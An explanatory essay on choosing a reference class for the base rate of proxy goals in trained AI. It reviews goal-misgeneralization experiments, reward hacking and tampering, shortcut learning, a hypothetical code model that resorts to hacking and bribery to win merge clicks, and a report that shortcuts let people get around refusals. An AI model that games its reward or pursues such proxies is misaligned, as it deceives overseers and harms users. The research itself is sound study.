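# Choosing a reference class for the base rate of proxy goals in AI

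## What a reference class is and why the choice matters here

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. An insurer estimating the chance of a fire in a particular house, for example, counts fires among similar houses. The share of those houses that had a fire is the base rate, the frequency of the outcome within the class. The base rate usually serves as a prior, the probability the insurer assigns before looking at evidence specific to that house.

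People who think about the risks of advanced AI face a similar question. Companies build AI agents by training them, and training does not let anyone specify an agent's goals directly. How likely, then, is a trained agent that nobody has studied yet to pursue a proxy, something that was merely correlated with what its designers wanted? The agents that worry people most do not exist yet, so people use the track records of game-playing programs, image classifiers, chatbots or human beings instead. The estimate depends a great deal on which record they pick.

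### Intended goals, training objectives and proxies

Suppose a company wants a warehouse robot that carries damaged parcels to a repair bench. This is the intended goal, which is what the designers want the trained system to pursue. The engineers use reinforcement learning, a method in which the system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that rewarded actions become more likely. They give the robot one point for each damaged parcel that reaches the bench. This rule is the training objective, the criterion that training actually applies.

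In the training warehouse, staff put orange tape on every damaged parcel and on nothing else, so a robot that fetches taped parcels earns as many points as one that fetches damaged parcels. The company then moves the robot to a second warehouse, where orange tape marks fragile goods. If the robot still steers around the forklifts but piles intact crates of glassware on the bench, it is pursuing a proxy goal, which is something that coincided with the intended goal in training and that the system pursues even where the two differ.

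The reward in this story was correct. The failure is goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained on a correct objective competently pursues a different goal in new situations. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an invented example with the same structure. An agent earns reward for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore score the same in training, but they score differently if the doors are blue.

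In a variant of this example, damage is hard to detect automatically, so the engineers give the robot a point for every *taped* parcel that reaches the bench. The robot may behave in the second warehouse just as before, but the fault now lies in the training objective. This is reward misspecification, in which the objective fails to capture the intended goal and so rewards behaviour nobody wanted. (Many writers call it a failure of "outer alignment", and goal misgeneralization a failure of "inner alignment".) Someone watching the robot would have to read the reward code to tell which of the two had happened.

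*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can happen at once, when designers specify the goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes badly from the imperfect version. Real cases can also be hard to sort. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) discusses InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but that still gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. The model may have seen few harmful questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told its human raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so they may have rewarded this sort of answer, in which case the training objective was at fault. One of the model's creators guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, and Shah and colleagues left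 the case open.

The distinction matters because the two kinds of cases are evidence of different things. Past cases of misspecified rewards mostly show how often engineers write bad scoring rules, and more careful engineers might do better. Cases of goal misgeneralization show that even a good rule can fail to determine which goal the system learns. Someone who only wants the total chance of a proxy goal could pool the two, but the pooled rate applies to a new system only if its designers are about as careful as past designers.

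Definitions of goal misgeneralization also differ a little, which affects what gets into the count. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare two explanations of the path τ that a system takes through a new environment. Either the path comes from an agent that is maximizing some reward, or it comes from a "device", a fixed policy that optimizes nothing. The system has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and, on average, the agent explanation makes its paths more probable than the device explanation does:

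p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Shah and colleagues extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning and add the condition that the system must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after quick tuning. A robot that fetches taped parcels and could not readily learn to recognize damage would meet Langosco and colleagues' definition but not Shah and colleagues'. Neither definition requires the system to store a goal internally. Both exclude systems that simply break, such as a robot that drives into a wall in the second warehouse. Anyone computing a frequency has to decide whether to include those broken systems in the denominator, because dropping them raises the apparent rate of proxies.

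### One case, many classes

Suppose a passenger wants to know whether tonight's train, a Friday evening train with new carriages, will be late. On her line, one train in twenty runs late, but the rate is one in four on Friday evenings and one in fifty among trains with new carriages. All three figures may be accurate, yet they give her three different answers. This is the reference class problem: any single case belongs to many classes, the frequency of the outcome differs between them, and nothing in the case marks one class as the right one.

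The English logician John Venn described the problem in 1866, in his *Logic of Chance*. In one example, he considers whether a thirty-year-old pauper with tuberculosis will live another year. In Venn's imaginary statistics, 99 in 100 men of thirty survive the year, as do 19 in 20 paupers of that age, but only one in three people with tuberculosis.

Venn thought the difficulty mild when the classes nest inside one another, as farmers do within men and men within animals. The wider class is then just a less suitable version of the narrower one. He found it much worse when the classes cross. Suppose that nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine in ten consumptives benefit from it. Both tables apply to a consumptive Englishman, but they give opposite predictions. Most people would go by the state of his lungs and ignore his birthplace. Venn agreed that this was sensible,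 but noted that it relies on knowledge the tables do not contain. An insurance office with many such clients could in principle use either table and come out right in the long run, but that doesn't help someone asking about one man or one AI system.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects people who treat probability as a degree of belief, as well as those who define it as frequency. He argued that it arises for some versions of each of the main interpretations of probability: the classical one, which counts equally possible outcomes; the logical one, which measures how strongly evidence supports a conclusion; the propensity view, which locates probability in physical tendencies; and the subjectivist view, which identifies it with degrees of belief. A subjectivist who asks only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other never has to choose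 a class, but Hájek objected that such theories don't make clear why anyone should let probabilities guide what they do. He did think that part of the problem dissolves once we accept that every probability is a probability *given* something, because we can then stop looking for the one true probability of an event. That leaves the practical question of which conditions to take as given.

The same argument has come up in medicine. Jonathan Fuller proposed reading the probabilities that doctors apply to individual patients as degrees of belief, partly to avoid such difficulties. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replied that the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should inform the judgement, and that Fuller's proposal does not address it.

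Researchers estimating other probabilities about AI have also faced the problem of choosing a reference class. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) presents a statistical model for estimating whether an AI system is conscious. One can read its prior as the proportion of conscious systems within a class of similar ones. A larger class would supply more data but fit the system under study less well. The researchers called the choice of class contentious and settled for treating the large language models of 2024 as a single system. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes for the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 and got priors from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

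A spread like that invites the objection that this is "reference-class tennis", in which two sides propose competing classes and end up with the intuitions they started with. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not damning. Some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them at least shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low number. That seems right, and it applies as much to proxy goals as to extinction.

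### The system in question and its possible relatives

The target system is a future AI agent built in two stages. Its developers first pretrain a neural network, mostly by having it predict enormous amounts of human writing, which gives it broad knowledge before it has received any reward. They then train it further by reinforcement learning on tasks, and use it in situations its training did not include. The prior applies to such an agent after training ends and before anyone has examined it.

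Shah and colleagues described a scenario close to this in 2022. A company takes a pretrained code model and rewards it when human programmers prefer its proposed changes to a codebase. The company wants useful software, but the model learns to get people to click the "merge" button and eventually resorts to hacking and bribery to get those clicks. Shah and colleagues considered the story quite implausible as written and offered it only to show how the mechanism could play out. Coding agents trained in roughly this way have since become ordinary products, which makes the story's setting realistic but not its ending.

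Such a system belongs to several overlapping classes, like the consumptive Englishman. It is trained with reinforcement learning, as are agents that play video games. Those agents provide the clearest demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, and people rely on them heavily. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses them to illustrate how a system can stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites them for the much broader claim that an agent given a benign goal will not reliably do what the human meant by it.

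The target is also a neural network, like the image and text classifiers that rely on shortcuts. Shortcuts are features that predict the label in the training data but not in general. Shah and colleagues treat these classifiers as a warning, because developers often fail to include the relevant variety in training data even for image classification, and an agent acting in the world will meet far more kinds of change. Language models caught reward hacking are even closer to the target. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that reward tampering, where an agent interferes with the reward itself, can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization, although reward hacking looks at first like reward misspecification.

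The most famous comparison is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, including its effect on the reproduction of relatives, but humans ended up caring about things like food and love. Langosco and colleagues take this to illustrate a general phenomenon, that complex environments are full of proxies that are easier to pursue than the original goal. Hubinger and colleagues are more cautious and call the comparison an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof. The essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that the same history is a success, because human intelligence enormously increased our inclusive genetic fitness.

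Another essay, *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, grants only that evolution shows a mismatch is possible, and objects to using such a broad class. Nobody would estimate the casualties of the war in Ukraine from the average of past wars, because even poor evidence about the actual war is far better. Likewise, the essay argues, experiments on AI systems now provide better evidence than analogies that might have been reasonable in 2005. This is a good objection to relying on evolution, but we still have to choose a class. Experiments on today's systems are also past cases, and they are evidence about a future agent only to the extent that it resembles those systems.

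Two rival comparisons come out of the same debate. A reader replying to that essay preferred a comparison to human learning within a lifetime, where the brain's reward circuitry corresponds to the training objective and a person's values are the result. The reader thought this mechanism was closer to a language model's and led to different conclusions from those people draw from evolution. Others use selective breeding of animals as the comparison. Breeders, unlike natural selection, choose what to select for, but they also start with an animal whose basic traits they already know.

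### What counts as one case

A base rate depends on what counts as one case, and these comparisons use different units. Langosco and colleagues, for example, trained game-playing agents repeatedly with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of training), and the agents consistently went wrong in the same way. We could count each run as a case, or each game. If a researcher trained 80 agents in one game and five in each of four others, and all 80 learned a proxy while the other 20 learned the intended goal, the base rate would be 80 percent by training run but 20 percent by game. The 80 runs would be good evidence that this one game reliably produces a proxy, but they would provide very little evidence about the next game.

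The natural unit for language models might be the model, but each model attempts a vast number of tasks and may exploit the scoring in one and work honestly in the next. If one exploit is enough to make a model a case, nearly every widely used model could count, while counting attempts by the same models might give a tiny fraction. For natural selection, the unit is presumably a species, so humanity supplies only one case, and nobody can rerun human evolution to get another. The question about the target system concerns one model produced by one long training process covering many environments, and hardly any of the available evidence is about cases of that kind.

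The base rate also depends on how cases get into the record. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, so the examples reveal little about how likely it is in practice. A class made up only of published failures has a base rate of 100 percent by construction. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about the evolution comparison, one character objects that engineers train deep learning systems for very specific tasks all the time and get what they trained for. Those successes belong in the denominator, but hardly anyone writes them up as evidence about goals. Shah and colleagues propose a more systematic approach: vary features at test time that stayed fixed throughout training, and measure what fraction of them lead to goal misgeneralization. Each case would then be a feature of the environment, which is yet another unit to count.

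## Game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning

In a video game, researchers can specify the reward exactly, train an agent, and then move a single object to find out what the agent learned to pursue. Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind in deep reinforcement learning, where the agent is a neural network. They used Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games in which a program generates new levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few. Their agents were trained from scratch and received only the screen's pixels as input. Training typically used 100,000 levels and took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

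### Coins, cheese, gems and keys

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent still ran competently to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin, though it missed a visible coin less often than it would have missed an invisible one. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found almost no difference in score between a visible and an invisible coin.

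When just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the new levels. Shah and colleagues found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

The agent might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level rather than to go right. The training method uses an "actor", which picks the moves, and a "critic", which predicts future reward. Langosco and colleagues checked the critic on 950 images and found that its predictions were much higher at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. They then let the agent pass through the end wall. An actor heading for the wall would have stopped there or gone back to it, but the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases. The same training run had produced different proxies in the actor and the critic, and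 anyone who had recorded the case as "go to the wall" would have mispredicted the agent's behaviour.

In the maze experiments, the agent, drawn as a mouse, had to find a target. In Maze I, the target was a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. The mouse learned to go to the corner and kept doing so when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues also tried placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner. The mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, so an agent can learn a proxy even if it doesn't perfectly match the intended goal.

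In Maze II, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead, and the agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). Nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. Langosco and colleagues call the result misgeneralization only by assuming that the designers wanted lines, and the same agent would have counted as a success if they had wanted yellow objects.

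Keys and Chests rewards the agent for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Langosco and colleagues suggest that pursuing keys was easier to learn because keys appear more often than the reward.

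### Telling a wrong goal from a breakdown

To separate a wrong goal from a breakdown, Langosco and colleagues' test asks whether the agent explanation or the device explanation makes a path τ more probable. Each probability is a weighted sum:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The upper line, the "agent mixture", is the probability that an agent pursuing a reward function R would follow this path, weighted by a prior η(R) and summed over every candidate R. The lower line, the "device mixture", is the corresponding sum over fixed rules d, which map what is directly ahead to a move.

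Langosco and colleagues computed both mixtures in a 20-by-20 grid where any accessible square could be the goal. The probability that an agent was responsible was 0.9999 for paths that led to the goal's old location after the goal had moved and about 0.07 for mostly random paths, so the test correctly separated the two kinds of failure. But the paths came from simple rules designed to imitate trained networks. For CoinRun and the other games, the claim that the agent has a goal rests on watching it play and on follow-up experiments like the permeable wall. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments and that a useful prior over goals is hard to define.

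The definition also requires the agent to earn low reward but doesn't specify how low, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. An agent that reaches the displaced coin in half of its games could be counted either way. This ambiguity hardly matters when demonstrating that the failure can happen, but it does matter when estimating how often it happens.

### Proxies without a moved target

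Shah and colleagues added examples that don't involve moving the reward. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster hits it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters. They trained the agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, and then had it play for 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The misgeneralization was partial, since the agent still collected a fair number of apples. Training on games of 100 steps eliminated the problem.

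In Tree Gridworld, the agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. It learns continuously, with no separate test phase. As it got better at chopping, it usually felled every tree, then earned almost no reward for a long time before learning to chop sustainably. Someone examining the agent would record a proxy goal ("chop as fast as possible") at its early peak but none at the end.

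Shah and colleagues' most striking example came from an agent that other researchers had trained to learn by watching. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world in a particular order, and during training a partner that knew the order often led the way. When Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and scored far worse than random play. The agent's inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information needed to notice the problem.

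### How rare the revealing situations can be

Adding a few revealing levels corrected the CoinRun agent, but how many are needed in general? Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved two theorems on this question in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still lose more than some amount C of the intended reward, with total reward scaled from 0 to 1. A share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are distinguishing. In the remaining levels, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly also pursues the intended goal perfectly. Real training never finds the best policy, so they assume only that it ends within ε of the best average reward.

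Their first theorem covers ordinary training, which maximizes average reward. If α ≤ ε, some policy is good enough to end training but pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best achievable reward there. It is good enough because a proxy-pursuing policy loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. Suppose training stops within 0.05 of the best score and 3% of levels are distinguishing. Pursuing the proxy lowers the average score by at most 0.03, so training may never correct it. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, and the proxy loses more than half the available reward in each, the average loss in deployment exceeds 0.45.

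The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they describe what is possible and leave out the network's tendencies.

The second theorem covers a different training objective, which is to minimize the agent's worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between the reward a policy earns in a level and the most that any policy could earn there. During training, an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is greatest. A policy within ε of the optimum on this objective is also within ε of the best achievable reward under *any* mix of deployment levels, however rare the distinguishing levels were originally. An agent that ignored the cheese would have high regret in levels where the cheese had been moved, so the adversary would keep picking those levels. The guarantee requires that the adversary can produce such levels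 and that the reward is correct in them.

The experiments used three grid mazes modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. The share of distinguishing levels, α, was zero or between 0.001% and 10%, with 100% as a comparison. Ordinary training produced proxy-seeking agents until α reached about 10% in two mazes and about 1% in the third. In the third maze, longer training helped when α was 0.1%, but at lower values even 1.5 billion steps weren't enough to match the regret-based methods. The strongest of these methods, which was given the best possible score for every level, resisted the proxy in all three mazes at every nonzero α tested. Without those scores, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests because it misjudged where the agent was falling short.

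So the 2% that was enough in CoinRun would have been too little in two of these mazes. The share needed depends on the game, and nobody has a formula that predicts it for a new environment.

### Whether the same proxy comes back

A proxy may also depend on incidental details of the setup. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified Maze II. Shrinking the original game's images for the agent had made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. After they redrew the objects to remove this difference, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when they used a green line instead, many agents preferred the line.

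Their explanation is that a screen makes yellow from red and green, and each agent had learned to spot the target mainly through one of these channels. Which channel it used was arbitrary and could change with the random seed, so the original result doesn't show a general preference for colour over shape. They also found unusual agents that would not show up in a few repeated runs. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one stayed highly capable while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line.

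Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference, with shape tending to matter more than colour. They trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, and trained some of them to reach a second object in a second stage. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were coherent enough that, by giving each object a score for each agent, Brown and Young could predict which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. A simple model fitted only to agents trained in one stage also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. If something like this worked for large systems, it would be much better than a base rate, because it would use the training history of the system in question. So far it has been tested only on one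 network design in one kind of maze, with one random seed per agent.

### What the games say about frequency

Langosco and colleagues ran experiments in four settings, and agents learned a proxy goal in all four. But they designed each experiment to produce this failure, by combining training levels in which some proxy fit the reward with test levels in which it didn't. The results show that goal misgeneralization is possible, and perhaps that it's easy to produce, but not how common it is.

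Calling CoinRun contrived is a bit too strong. Shah and colleagues point out that the coin is at the right-hand end of the level by default, so Langosco and colleagues already had the flawed training levels and only had to design the test. Shah and colleagues also describe the agent that followed its partner as found "in the wild". These two are better evidence that proxies arise in ordinary research, but they are still cases that somebody noticed, and there is no count of the agents that learned the intended goal.

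Standard Atari games might provide such a count, since nobody designed them to expose proxies. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) trained or collected agents for these games and tested them on modified versions, most of which were easier. In Pong, for example, agents had learned to rely on the opponent's paddle, which tracks the ball, and they played worse when the opponent stood still. Even the deep learning method that held up best lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 modified games, while human players improved on most of them.

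Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 modifications partly because most agents did badly on them, so this result should not be read as a base rate of two in three. A Pong agent that starts missing the ball has mostly lost its skill, which is not goal misgeneralization under either definition. The case that looks most like a rival goal is Kangaroo, where agents fight enemies instead of rescuing the kangaroo's child. But the game awards points for punching enemies, so the cause may be a flawed training objective.

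Defenders of the demonstrations can reply that the conditions behind them are common. Langosco and colleagues list two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization: training must be varied enough that the agent's skills still work in new settings, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but stop correlating with it later. They call both "quite weak", because almost every real problem requires varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. Shah and colleagues make a similar point about features that never change during training. An AI trained in recent decades, for example, has no experience of a major world war or of a world where quantum computers have replaced ordinary ones.

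This is a good reply, but it only covers part of the question. Call it an opportunity when some proxy fits the training and later comes apart from the intended goal. Then, roughly:

P(proxy goal) = P(opportunity) × P(training picks the proxy | opportunity)

The reply gives a reason to think that the first factor is high. Langosco and colleagues say that their conditions are not sufficient and that the outcome depends mostly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to learn some patterns more readily than others. The first factor is one by design in these games, so they can only inform the second, which varies a lot. The agents usually learn a proxy that is easy to detect and fits every training level, but often don't if a few percent of levels contradict it. The frequency for the target system therefore depends heavily on how often its training leaves a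 tempting proxy uncontradicted, which maze experiments cannot determine.

### Small networks and the target system

The agents in these games are also very different from the target system. Brown and Young's networks have 4.8 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a modern language model. More importantly, the CoinRun agent learned only from the game, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training. It had no other source of information about what its designers wanted. The target system will already have learned a good deal in pretraining about what people want.

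Such knowledge can at least help in spotting the ambiguity. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) described Maze I to the language model GPT-4 Turbo and asked how training might go wrong. In 80% of queries, its answer identified that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart. They then used the model's judgements of sample runs to train the mouse further. The mouse got better at finding displaced cheese for seven of the ten region sizes they tried, though not when the cheese had always been in exactly the same place. However, GPT-4 Turbo had been asked to look for such problems, and a system that can identify a proxy when asked may still pursue one.

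Shah and colleagues give an example of this gap. They prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknowns to ask about. When given 6 + 2, Gopher output "What's 6?", despite an instruction to give the answer once all the variables were known. Gopher is an old model and this case involved no reinforcement learning, but it shows that pretraining on human text doesn't rule out the same kind of error.

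Brown and Young's two-stage agents resemble the target in another way, because the target is also trained in stages. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even when they concerned features the second stage never rewarded. If this carries over to the target, reinforcement learning will modify whatever tendencies pretraining leaves behind, instead of creating goals from scratch. The analogy is loose, since the first stage in the mazes was reinforcement learning towards a goal, and pretraining is not.

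These differences could push the estimate either way. A pretrained system is more likely to have a concept of the intended goal, which should make that goal easier to learn. But it also knows about graders, test scores and "merge" buttons, which can coincide with good work during training, so it could learn to pursue proxies that were not available to a mouse in a maze.

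## Image and text classifiers that learn shortcuts

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as a photograph or a pair of sentences. Engineers train it on examples people have already labelled, then usually test it on more examples from the same collection. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many puzzling failures of neural networks come from relying on shortcuts, which these tests can't detect because the shortcuts work on data like the training data and fail elsewhere. One network recognized cows on grass but not on a beach, because the cows in its training photographs usually stood on grass.

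Geirhos and colleagues illustrated this by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on more pictures with the same layout can't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers broke the link between shape and location, the network did no better than guessing, so it had learned the location rule.

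This situation is usually called underspecification, meaning that several rules fit the training data equally well. Most people would classify by shape, but nothing in the pictures makes shape the right answer. The network's inductive biases determine which rule it learns, and Geirhos and colleagues trace those biases to its architecture, training data, loss function and optimization method. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have learned the location rule in this example. The standard loss function for classifiers also encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple rule that works. Collecting more data often doesn't help, because cows stand on grass in large collections of photographs too.

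As with the games, a classifier learns a shortcut only if the data contains one and training produces a model that uses it. Classifiers are useful here because researchers can often measure these two conditions separately.

### Hospitals and pneumonia

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. They scored their networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

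A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 0.861 on the first test. Another network identified the hospital for over 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It relied partly on metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital.

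To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both systems had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those systems and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new X-rays from the two systems and 0.641 on those from Indiana. The training sets had the same number of patients and pneumonia cases, so this is strong evidence that the network used the hospital an X-ray came from to predict pneumonia when the rates differed.

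The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 mostly reflects how much the shortcut had inflated the combined score. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, so it did about as well in Indiana as within a single hospital system. In the experiment with altered rates, the Indiana score itself fell, but the estimates are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases.

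Newer X-ray models still appear to use shortcuts. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to X-rays of people with no findings. This changed the predictions for *other* diseases in every model tested. Even in the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for all the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points. The generator may have caused some of this, because it often enlarged the heart when asked to add something else. Training on the edited images largely removed the effect but introduced a new shortcut. The retrained model tended to miss a disease when another was present, apparently because each edited image had only one added disease.

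### Texture and shape

The best-known claim about what image networks rely on, that convolutional networks are biased towards texture, is now disputed. Many researchers drew this conclusion from a 2019 study in which Geirhos and others combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Networks tended to classify the images by texture, while people tended to go by shape.

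*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) found several flaws in that experiment. The texture covered the background as well as the object, and it also carried colour and bits of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one kind of information at a time in 800 photographs. ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away much of the texture. It kept only 28% when they disrupted local shape by cutting each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces. On the shuffled images, people kept 76%, the same kind of network with a modern training recipe kept 62%, and CLIP, a model trained to match images to text, did about as well as people.

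Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some of this improvement may come from modern training methods that already distort images in similar ways. But if they are right, researchers spent years attributing the networks' behaviour to the wrong feature, and it would be easy to make the same mistake with the CoinRun agent. It is also debatable whether relying on local shape is a shortcut, since an animal's ears and paws are part of what makes it that animal. Burgert and colleagues found that networks depend more on texture in satellite images, but that may not be a shortcut either, since texture may be the best way to recognize a ploughed field.

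### Word overlap and other cues in text

The classic example in text comes from natural language inference, where a model classifies whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues tested whether models were just checking for shared words. Their test set, HANS, includes pairs like "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", which share every word even though the second doesn't follow from the first.

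In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) repeated the test on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, after training them on a standard inference dataset. BERT got about 84% of the ordinary test pairs right but only 52% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. RoBERTa, which had more extensive pretraining, got 74% on HANS.

Ravuru and Srivastava also looked for shortcuts nobody had specified in advance. They had a language model propose surface patterns, such as a negative word in the second sentence, and used statistical tests to select ten that predicted the label. To see whether the classifiers used a pattern, they had a language model rewrite sentences to remove it while preserving the meaning, then measured how the predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on one particular pattern that was among the most strongly associated with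 a label, so a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

These figures come close to measuring the chance that training picks a proxy when one is available, which is the rate we want, but they don't transfer easily. Three of the ten patterns are versions of word overlap, so the ten are not independent cases. The rate also changes with the task. Both models used all ten patterns found in a dataset of toxic comments, while BERT used none of the 13 testable patterns in film reviews. However, the film-review patterns were mostly words like "wonderful", which a classifier of opinions is supposed to use.

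More pretraining seems to help with only some shortcuts. RoBERTa did much better than BERT on word overlap, but slightly worse on comments where mentioning an identity group wrongly suggested toxicity. This matters for the target system, which will have had far more pretraining than either.

Researchers have also found shortcuts in large language models. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that these models rely on correlations between a sentence's grammatical form and its subject area, and that people can exploit this to get around a model's refusals. The explanation is speculative for GPT-4o and Llama 4, because the researchers couldn't confirm that the training data contained the correlation. They also left out reasoning models, which are closer to the target. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which language models given arithmetic in unfamiliar symbols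 fell back on learned associations instead of reasoning abstractly, and other work in which models did better on public maths benchmarks than on equivalent private ones. The benchmark gap may reflect memorized questions more than a shortcut in the sense used here.

### How often shortcuts occur

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) states that "many, if not most" datasets contain shortcuts. Classifiers trained on those datasets could learn the shortcuts, but this judgement doesn't establish how often they do.

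Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, came closer to counting these shortcuts. They screened all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, for features that a network associates with a class although they aren't part of the object. For each class, they extracted ten patterns that strongly affected the network's decision, and a person checked whether each pattern showed something other than the object. They found 322 such features in 233 classes. For instance, bird feeders are at least partly visible in about 30% of the hummingbird photographs, and several networks label a picture of a feeder without a bird "hummingbird".

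The rate is 23% if we count classes and 100% if we count networks, because Neuhaus and colleagues screened only one network and it had many of these features. Neither figure means that the network usually gets hummingbirds wrong. They point out that a network can learn what a hummingbird looks like and still associate the feeder with it, and that this need not lower its test score.

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 86 algorithms that researchers had tested on data from outside the original source. Of these, 70 (81%) did worse on the outside data. Performance fell by 0.05 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 42 (49%) and by 0.10 or more for 21 (24%). Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found an average performance drop of 6% in the 77 studies that allowed a comparison, with results ranging from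 a 4% improvement to a 44% decline.

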